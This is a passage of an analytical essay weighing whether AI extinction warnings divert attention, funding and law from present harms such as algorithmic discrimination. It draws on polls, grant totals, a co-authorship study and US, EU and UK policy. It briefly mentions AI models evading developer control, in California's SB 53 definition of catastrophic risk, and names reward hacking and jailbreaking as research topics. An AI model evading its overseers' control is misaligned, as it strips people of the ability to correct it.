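| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A month after extinction led the news, far more people saw a high risk of job losses or growing inequality than of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi likewise found that people think nearer harms are more likely. The warnings could still have reduced concern about these harms, because the same people might have worried even more about inequality if extinction had not been leading the news.

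Earlier polls can't settle that either. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, before the summer's incidents, in which 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points in a year. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen by 11 points to 55 percent. The difference between 70 percent in March and 65 percent in October isn't evidence of distraction, because expecting fewer jobs is not the same as seeing a high risk that many will disappear. To measure distraction, a pollster would have to ask identical questions about particular harms before and after a wave of warnings.

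Differences between the parties hint that worries about extinction and inequality don't compete. In the October poll, 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality, while 40 and 24 percent saw a high risk of extinction. If fear of extinction used up people's concern, the party more worried about extinction should be less worried about inequality, but it is more worried about both. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in a poll from 18 to 21 September, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Party loyalty may explain much of this, since President Trump has called the warnings a hoax and Democrats worry more about inequality whatever its cause. Still, the pattern matches what affect generalisation would predict.

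The September polls, taken after weeks of headlines about machines that might kill everyone, also offer evidence on whether talk of runaway machines makes people forget who is behind them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people using it to harm others. Quinnipiac's analyst reported the same order of concern. People in the CBS survey also tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves, and 86 percent in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for those companies.

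## Where do money and researchers go?

Budgets are a better place than opinion polls to look for crowding out, in which more money for one problem reduces funding for another, because people can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time but a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Crowding out is still hard to measure, since many grants don't fit neatly under either present harms or catastrophic risk.

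### Grants for present harms

The largest recent pledge is probably from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard. In October 2025 it promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, but spending has started slowly. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first round, in May 2026, and the coalition's promise of a further $10 million through an open call that summer. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) lists Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, among the groups given $500,000 each.

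Not all of this money goes to fighting injustice. The coalition's fields include the arts, education and security, and its first grants fund investigative journalism and policy research, but also guidance for institutions that want to adopt AI. Its members also make their own AI grants, such as the Ford grants that Grunewald tracked in 2023. These foundations may therefore spend more or less than $500 million on present harms.

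### Grants for catastrophic risk

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, long a major funder of AI safety, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting people and setting up organisations). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals exclude biosecurity, which received another $150 million or more in the first part of 2026, some of it presumably for dangers unrelated to AI.

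Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that will research how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Humanity AI coalition has pledged less than that per year on average. But the safety grants are commitments, and some will take years to spend. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three.

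The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, could eventually outspend everyone else. Its stake was valued at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, though that total covers disease research, jobs, community groups and "AI resilience".

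The resilience programme comes closest to work on catastrophic risk. Its head, Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in June in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and human control of AI models. It also covers AI's effects on young people, which most campaigners would call a present harm.

The foundation's community grants are even harder to classify. In October 2026 it gave $50 million to 163 local charities, arts groups and news organisations to explore how AI might help their work, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* (2025) reports that few recipients in the previous round specialised in technology and that some were dance companies. It would be misleading to credit this money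 to either side, because helping such groups try out AI is neither auditing biased software nor preventing extinction.

Governments also pay for work on catastrophic risk through their AI institutes. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. The institute now runs the Alignment Project, a research fund that had grown to more than £27 million and supported 60 projects by the end of its first round, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. About a fifth came from OpenAI, and other backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so the total mixes public and company money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the institute's large pool of expert-reviewed proposals as one reason for the company's contribution.

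Public money for present harms is spread more widely. When a data protection authority investigates a benefits algorithm, or a court hears an appeal from someone the algorithm wrongly accused, a general budget covers the cost. Comparing only special AI funds would therefore make governments look less interested in present harms than they are.

### How the sums compare

| Funder | Amount | What the figure covers |
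|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million pledged over five years | AI's effects on work, democracy, education, the arts and security |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, some lasting several years |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience programme | Over $130 million in preparation in June 2026 | Pandemics, cyberattacks, control of AI models, and young people |
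| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million, or about $36 million | Research on controlling advanced AI, with money from governments, charities and companies |

Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 are about ten times what Humanity AI has pledged for an average year. The ratio exaggerates the gap in yearly spending, since some of Coefficient's grants will last until 2028 or 2029. The comparison also leaves out universities, legal charities and the companies' own staff. But the way programmes are classified doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Even if the OpenAI Foundation's whole resilience programme counted as work on present harms, the two remaining sums for catastrophic risk would total about $1,036 million for 2026, compared with about $230 million for present harms.

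Funding from Humanity AI and Coefficient Giving is small compared with the cost of developing AI. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds its income, so OpenAI's total spending is higher. At that rate, OpenAI burns an amount equal to Humanity AI's average yearly pledge in about 20 hours and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion in about eight days.

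One side can be better funded without having taken money from the other. Coefficient's largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If the couple had never heard of AI catastrophe, they might have spent the money on malaria, or kept it. Critics can still call the division wrong, but that is a claim about which work deserves priority, not about whether one side took the other's money.

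### The gap between safety and ethics researchers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "predictive policing". Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they had a language model judge each paper's main topic from its title and abstract, which left 6,442 papers.

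Each paper then received a score:

score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched

A paper that matches "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking" but no ethics keyword scores 1 and counts as purely safety. If it also matches "racial bias", it scores two thirds and counts as mixed. A paper that matches only ethics keywords scores 0. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, combining all of that author's papers.

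| | Only safety | Only ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

Only one of the eight groups of safety keywords concerns catastrophic and existential outcomes, so the near tie in papers doesn't mean that half of these researchers study catastrophe. Other groups cover robustness, honesty and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The language model's instructions gave a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of a safety paper, and many people who care about present harms would want such a method.

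The tie also depends on which conferences Roytburg and Miller chose. AIES and FAccT, which centre on ethics and accountability, supplied 1,349 of the papers, while the one conference specialising in secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied 112. Safety researchers also publish a good deal in preprints and company reports, which the study left out. But in a test, the keyword search missed a fifth of the known ethics papers and about a tenth of the safety papers, so ethics may be undercounted too.

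The best-known result is that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties stay inside one community. For safety researchers alone the figure is 73.5 percent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 percent. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but the reason is that a tie between the communities counts against each of them and only once in the total. Out of 1,000 ties, these percentages imply roughly the following:

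| Tie | Number |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 469 |
| Two ethics authors | 362 |
| One of each | 169 |

Of 1,000 co-author ties, 831 stayed inside one community. Safety researchers were involved in 638 ties, 469 of them with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers were involved in 531, 362 of them with other ethics researchers. If the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the ties would have stayed inside one community, so the sizes of the two fields don't explain the separation.

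But the divide is probably narrower than the 83.1 percent figure suggests. The calculation works only if every author belongs to one side or the other, and 51 percent of the authors in the network are mixed. Roytburg and Miller apparently either left those authors out or assigned each of them to the nearer side. If they left them out, the figure excludes many of the people most likely to connect the communities. If they assigned them to a side, some ties "inside" a community belong to people who publish on both subjects.

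Another of their measures, the share of author pairs connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, supports the same conclusion. Among pairs with one safety and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were connected, below the 21.5 percent they would expect if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. The share was 23.6 percent for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

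Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two communities. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this dependence is a feature of the whole network, where popular co-authors tend to connect everyone.

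Research on co-authorship between the two fields suggests that the distraction argument is one of the disagreements behind the divide, but has not tested whether the argument has any basis. Rare co-authorship between cardiologists and dermatologists does not show that heart research takes money from skin research. Fields that share authors can also compete, since a researcher who works on both may have to drop one project to finish the other.

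Growth over time would be more informative. Roytburg and Miller chart both fields' yearly output from 2020 to 2025, but the 2025 data lacks papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two conferences that supplied 1,444 of the 6,442 papers. Those missing papers alone could explain a drop in 2025. Yearly counts also rise when conferences expand, so each field's share of all papers would better show whether one was losing ground.

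### What crowding out would look like

The most direct evidence would be a funder that moved money from present harms to catastrophic risk and gave that as its reason. Coefficient Giving is the obvious funder to check, since its AI budget has grown nearly sixfold in two years. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50 percent. We can roughly estimate how its budget was divided if we treat these figures as exactly $1 billion and 50 percent and assume that both pages count money in the same way.

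| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | $667 million | $1,000 million |
| AI safety, security, fieldbuilding and biosecurity | $198 million | $416 million |
| Everything else | $469 million | $584 million |

Coefficient Giving's funding for everything other than AI grew by about a quarter, although its share of the total fell from 70 to 58 percent. The organization says its grants for global health and farm animal welfare are also growing significantly in 2026. So the AI money did not come from cuts elsewhere in its budget. This only partly answers the critics, because the non-AI funding mostly supports work on poverty, health and animals rather than on biased software.

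A funder that supports both sides would make a better test. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and has also backed the AI Safety Fund, which technology companies and charities set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. If Packard's total budget stayed the same and its yearly grants to one side fell whenever its grants to the other rose, that would be good evidence of crowding out. So far, its support for both shows only that a foundation can fund both.

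Evidence could also come from researchers who change fields. Roytburg and Miller's data would help, but their author scores don't reflect when each paper was published. Someone who wrote two ethics papers in 2021 and two safety papers in 2024 can get the same score as someone who wrote one of each in both years. Sorting the papers of the 2,328 mixed authors by date would show whether more people moved from ethics to safety than the other way. Interviews could then show whether they moved because of grants, jobs or changed beliefs.

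People may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says its own staff's time is the main limit on its work, and it encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. A programmer who can audit hiring software also has skills that a safety laboratory wants. If the laboratory doubles her pay, a charity may lose its only auditor even though no foundation has cut its grant. But some of the new money is more likely to draw people from number theory than from fairness research. Coefficient gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

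The remaining test is whether funding or papers on present harms fall below their earlier trend when the other side's rise. The funding figures so far show no such drop. Humanity AI announced its $500 million in the same year that Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI commitments. This suggests that money isn't simply moving from one side to the other, but the AI boom may have increased funding for both, and present harms might have received more without the competition.

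Funding for research on present harms may fall for reasons unrelated to the rise in funding for work on extinction risk. In April 2025, while Coefficient's budget was rising, the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants connected with diversity and misinformation, subjects close to much research on present harms. The grants were cancelled because the Trump administration opposed such research, and it would probably have cancelled them even if nobody had ever warned of extinction.

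### Cuts to ethics and safety teams

Laboratories have cut teams on both sides. Google forced out Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its ethical AI team, in December 2020, though it maintained that she had resigned. Two months later it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the other co-lead. The conflict had nothing to do with a shift towards catastrophic risk. It began over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which criticised the kind of language model Google was developing.

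Twitter's layoffs are weaker evidence for the distraction argument than they first appear. Elon Musk, one of the best-known people to warn of superintelligence, bought the company in October 2022, and within weeks it had dismissed most of the team that studied bias in its algorithms. But Musk cut about half of all Twitter's staff at the same time, so concern about extinction is hardly needed to explain why the bias researchers lost their jobs.

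Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. Microsoft kept a separate office for responsible AI. An executive had told the ethics and society team that senior managers wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. The decision came before that spring's open letter and extinction statement, so neither could have caused it. In November 2023, after both had been published, Meta broke up its responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI, which again suggests that this work was competing mainly with products for money and staff.

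Safety teams have lost out in a similar way. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The company disbanded the team less than a year later, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 OpenAI also closed a group that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI.

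None of these cases looks like a transfer of posts from ethics to safety. To find one, a researcher would need staff lists from before and after each reorganisation, which companies rarely publish, and would also have to trace the budget. When Microsoft dropped its last seven ethicists, for example, the money for their salaries could have gone to researchers on catastrophic risk, to product engineers or to nobody.

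## Has law on catastrophic risk displaced law on discrimination?

Laws are easier to trace than company budgets because legislatures publish the texts and often their reasons. In 2025, California and New York passed their first laws on catastrophic AI risk. In 2026, Colorado repealed a pioneering law on algorithmic discrimination before it had taken effect, and the European Union postponed its rules for hiring and welfare software. The British and American governments had already turned away from work on bias. This sequence is consistent with catastrophic risk crowding out discrimination, but it could have other causes.

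Lawmakers had room for many AI bills. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 in state legislatures in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and almost 150 of them became law. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) cites slightly lower figures, 136 laws from 1,136 bills, and finds that only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies.

### The new laws on catastrophe

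California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first American safety law for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers.

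The statute's definition of catastrophic risk determines which harms it covers. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

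Harms that affect people one at a time will rarely meet this definition. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly claimed more than a billion US dollars in total, but SB 53 would not have covered it because the scheme used crude averaging, which needed no frontier model. Biased hiring software is outside SB 53's scope for similar reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois lawmakers took up the same class of harm in SB 315. Another Illinois bill, backed by OpenAI, would instead shield developers from liability for mass harm. The New American reports that this bill sets the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, and would require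 developers to publish certain documents.

These laws are weaker than one might expect given the fears behind them. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation, which equals about 12 minutes of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026.

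### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), applied to software that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. Its central rule required developers to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Employers and other users of the software also had to assess its effects every year.

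None of this came into force. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

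The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly assessments. A company must instead tell people that software will influence a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the software played. They can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the software and must not default to its output. That last condition would have helped in the Netherlands, where officials examined families without being told why the model had selected them.

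A rejected applicant will still find it hard to discover discrimination this way. Suppose software turns down 60 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of equally qualified White ones. Each rejected applicant may receive an accurate account of the decision, but the gap only appears when someone compares all the applications. The act requires companies to keep records for three years, but not to calculate or publish that comparison.

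Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix the problem before suing. The legislature set aside $46,190 to carry out the act for the first fiscal year, assuming that the state's law department would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

However, people can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, and the act confirms that both the maker and the user of the software may be liable. A vendor can't use a contract to make its customer pay for the vendor's own discrimination. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the risk of liability may lead companies to adopt the checks that the legislature removed. That is plausible for a large bank with a legal department, but a small landlord using rented software may never learn about the risk.

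California's and Colorado's laws moved in much the same direction.

| | Catastrophic risk in California | Discrimination in Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| **Version of 2024** | Safety tests and liability | Reasonable care and yearly assessments |
| **What happened to it** | The governor vetoed it | The legislature replaced it before it took effect |
| **Main duties now** | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Notify people, explain decisions and offer human review |
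| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $20,000 per violation |

The figure for the Colorado fine comes from National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). Fines could add up faster than the table suggests if every applicant who gets no explanation counts as a separate violation. Still, legislators in both states replaced duties to prevent harm with duties to disclose, which weakened the law on catastrophic risk as well as the law on discrimination.

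### Other rules on automated decisions

California also made new law on present harms. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have restricted how employers use software to manage and discipline workers, saying it was too broad. In 2026 the state adopted a narrower rule that bans employers from relying on AI alone to fire someone. Its value will depend on how carefully managers review each case, because a manager who approves dismissals without reading the files gives workers little protection.

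California regulators applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools from October 2025. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers announcing mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. So lawmakers continued to act on everyday harms after they became interested in catastrophic ones.

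Europe offers stronger evidence of displacement. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both discrimination and catastrophic risk. It classes software for hiring, credit, welfare and policing as "high-risk" and requires checks on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. It also requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The duties on general models began in August 2025, but in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

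The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, while its rules on systemic risk apply. A person whom hiring software unfairly rejects in 2026 therefore has to wait for protections that should already have arrived. But the European Commission said it postponed the duties because technical standards were not ready and companies needed simpler rules. The high-risk duties were also bound to meet wider resistance, because they affect thousands of businesses and the systemic-risk duties affect only a handful of laboratories. The high-risk duties have not been repealed, though a second postponement would make that less reassuring.

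### New York City's bias audits

Passing a law against biased software does not guarantee that anyone obeys it. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied example. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the previous year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

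For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose the software passes 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The selection rates are 50 and 30 percent, so the ratio for women is 0.6, below the regulators' threshold of 0.8. Yet the employer complies with Local Law 144 by publishing the figure, and can keep using the tool. The auditor makes the same calculation by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

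Pooling data can hide a disparity in these audits, as it did in the pymetrics hiring records. The city sometimes allows auditors to use data from several employers, so an audit might report a reassuring overall ratio without reporting the jobs where the ratio is much lower.

For a 2024 paper, *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices that a job applicant could find. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers that hadn't posted an audit did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules apply only if the software's score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight and that it therefore doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can't tell whether such an employer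 is exempt or evading the law, which the researchers called null compliance.

Employers also have an incentive not to publish. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones up to $1,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. An employer that expects a bad result may find it cheaper to claim an exemption.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had made little effort to find violations. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because candidates who receive no notice don't know there is anything to complain about. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

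Warnings of extinction can't explain most of this failure. The council set the fines in 2021, and the city settled the narrow definition in April 2023, within weeks of the open letter on pausing AI and before the statement on extinction. Colorado's new act avoids one of the mistakes by covering any software output that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it, so an employer can't escape the act just by giving the score slightly less weight than an interview.

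### Britain's institute drops bias

When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the government said it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the extreme possibility of losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit other crimes.

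This is the clearest case of crowding out in recent policy. A public body with limited staff was responsible for both kinds of harm, then dropped discrimination, and the government justified the change by the seriousness of the harms that remained. That justification strongly supports critics who say that attention to catastrophe pushes discrimination aside.

Still, the announcement doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe caused the change. Ministers listed bias alongside freedom of speech, treating it as a political controversy, as the new American administration did. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive caution about AI safety and "ideological bias" in AI. Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The British government wanted investment too, and it announced an agreement with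 Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute. A minister who wanted to please Washington and the industry would have had reason to drop bias even if nobody in the government had feared extinction.

The loss was also smaller than the announcement may suggest. Britain's Equality Act still applies to decisions made with software, and the data protection and equality regulators kept their powers. The Home Office's tests of police facial recognition, which found far more false matches for Black and Asian people, became public ten months after the institute changed its name. But the regulators don't have the institute's access to unreleased models, so bias in a new general model may now go unnoticed until people are using it.

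### Washington turns against both

The American government weakened work on discrimination and safety at the same time. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers to share safety test results with the government and directed agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. In March, the standards agency NIST sent new instructions to researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. Wired reported that the instructions dropped references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

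The attack on discrimination law went further. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages one group without a good reason, whether or not anyone intended it. This legal idea fits most of the findings about software, since the hospital algorithm and the face classifiers caused harm without a prejudiced programmer. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about workplace discrimination, then told its staff to close cases based only on it.

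An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring such cases themselves. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide, alleging that software from the company Workday disadvantages them. But workers have to find the disparity first, and without a federal investigator they may have no way to get the records that would show it.

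In July 2025 another order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That month's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also called for testing advanced models for national security dangers and for tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. As in Britain, policy gave more weight to the catastrophic risks that officials could describe as security matters than to bias.

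The Justice Department's attack on Colorado's law followed from this policy. An executive order of December 2025 had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), Proskauer believes this was the first attempt since the order to have one struck down. According to *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (Prentzel, 2026), the department's lawyers argued that the law "obligates AI developers and deployers to discriminate". They reasoned that a company can prevent unequal outcomes only by treating people differently according to race or sex. They also objected that the law exempted software used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* quotes the department's head of civil rights,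 Harmeet Dhillon, describing such requirements as "woke DEI ideology".

The argument has some force when measured outcomes differ between groups. To give COMPAS equal false positive rates for Black and White defendants, a court might have to use a different cut-off for each race. The argument has much less force against the hospital software, which became fairer when its makers predicted health rather than cost alone, without treating any patient differently because of race. Colorado's definition, quoted in National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), also covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. A company could have met much of its duty by looking for fixes like the one made to the hospital software.

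Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a July 2026 federal proposal aimed at state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the state had repealed it two months earlier.

### Why discrimination law lost ground

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, think the idea of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy. They point out that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in a speech in September 2023, and that the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047. They also cite critics who say that such proposals steer American debate towards speculative threats and away from immediate ones.

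Their examples are better evidence of influence than of displacement. The EU adopted its rules on hiring and welfare software after von der Leyen's speech, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If one kind of law displaced the other, the states that passed laws on catastrophic risk should be the ones that weakened laws on discrimination. But California has both SB 53 and new limits on automated firing, and Illinois lawmakers took up SB 315 in the same year that the state's ban on discriminatory hiring software took effect. Texas, which has no law like SB 53, passed a 2025 act under which disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that an AI system discriminates.

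This comparison is only suggestive, because some states are more inclined to regulate technology than others. Crowding out could also happen less visibly within a state. If a legislator's staff spend the spring on SB 53, a bill on welfare software may never get written, and a count of defeated bills would miss it. But lawmakers who explained a retreat gave other reasons. Mondaq reports that Colorado's legislators worried about overregulation and federal attempts to override state laws, and that the EU was about to delay its own rules. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado laws, said in an interview that with the first one he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

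Industry lobbying explains more of the pattern. Companies that want fewer obligations should push for disclosure rules instead of duties to prevent harm, whatever the harm is, and California and Colorado both ended up with disclosure rules. Several industry groups also opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, so they were hardly promoting law on catastrophic risk as a substitute for other regulation. The Illinois liability bill also fits this explanation, since a company that only wanted to shift attention from discrimination to catastrophe would have no reason to seek protection from lawsuits over catastrophe.

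Opponents of SB 1047 used the distraction argument against the bill. Members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill favoured hypothetical dangers over demonstrable ones such as discrimination and job losses. In The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, calls this "bad-faith whataboutism" and says it was the only time members of Congress had lobbied against one of his bills. Newsom's veto did nothing for victims of discrimination. It is hard to say how much lobbying money contributed, and the magazine's reporter spent hours trying to trace it without success.

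Political hostility to anti-discrimination policy explains quite well why the Justice Department based its case on equal protection, and perhaps partly explains why Britain gave up work on bias but kept work on weapons. Lobbying explains neither. Such hostility is the best explanation of American federal policy, where the same president restricted disparate-impact enforcement across the whole economy, not just in AI. But it can't easily explain why the Justice Department supported xAI in August 2026 against Minnesota's ban on software that produces fake nude pictures of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Sympathy for AI companies and dislike of state regulation can explain that decision.

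The explanations can also combine. xAI sued Colorado because it wanted fewer obligations, and the administration joined the suit for its own reasons. Their motives were separate, and neither depended on anyone fearing extinction. In New York City, a law with small fines and a broad exemption failed without opposition from the president.

### The argument about industry-backed bills

In October 2026 MIT Technology Review published an argument that the AI bills with industry support address the worst outcomes and ignore everyday harm. The texts of the bills support much of this argument. SB 53 applies only where there is at least a serious risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, so a company can comply while its chatbot gives bad advice to thousands of people one by one. Companies also have good reasons to prefer such a law, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The incidents it covers are rare,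 and several large developers were publishing safety frameworks before it required them to. A law on hiring software, by contrast, could lead to a claim from any rejected applicant.

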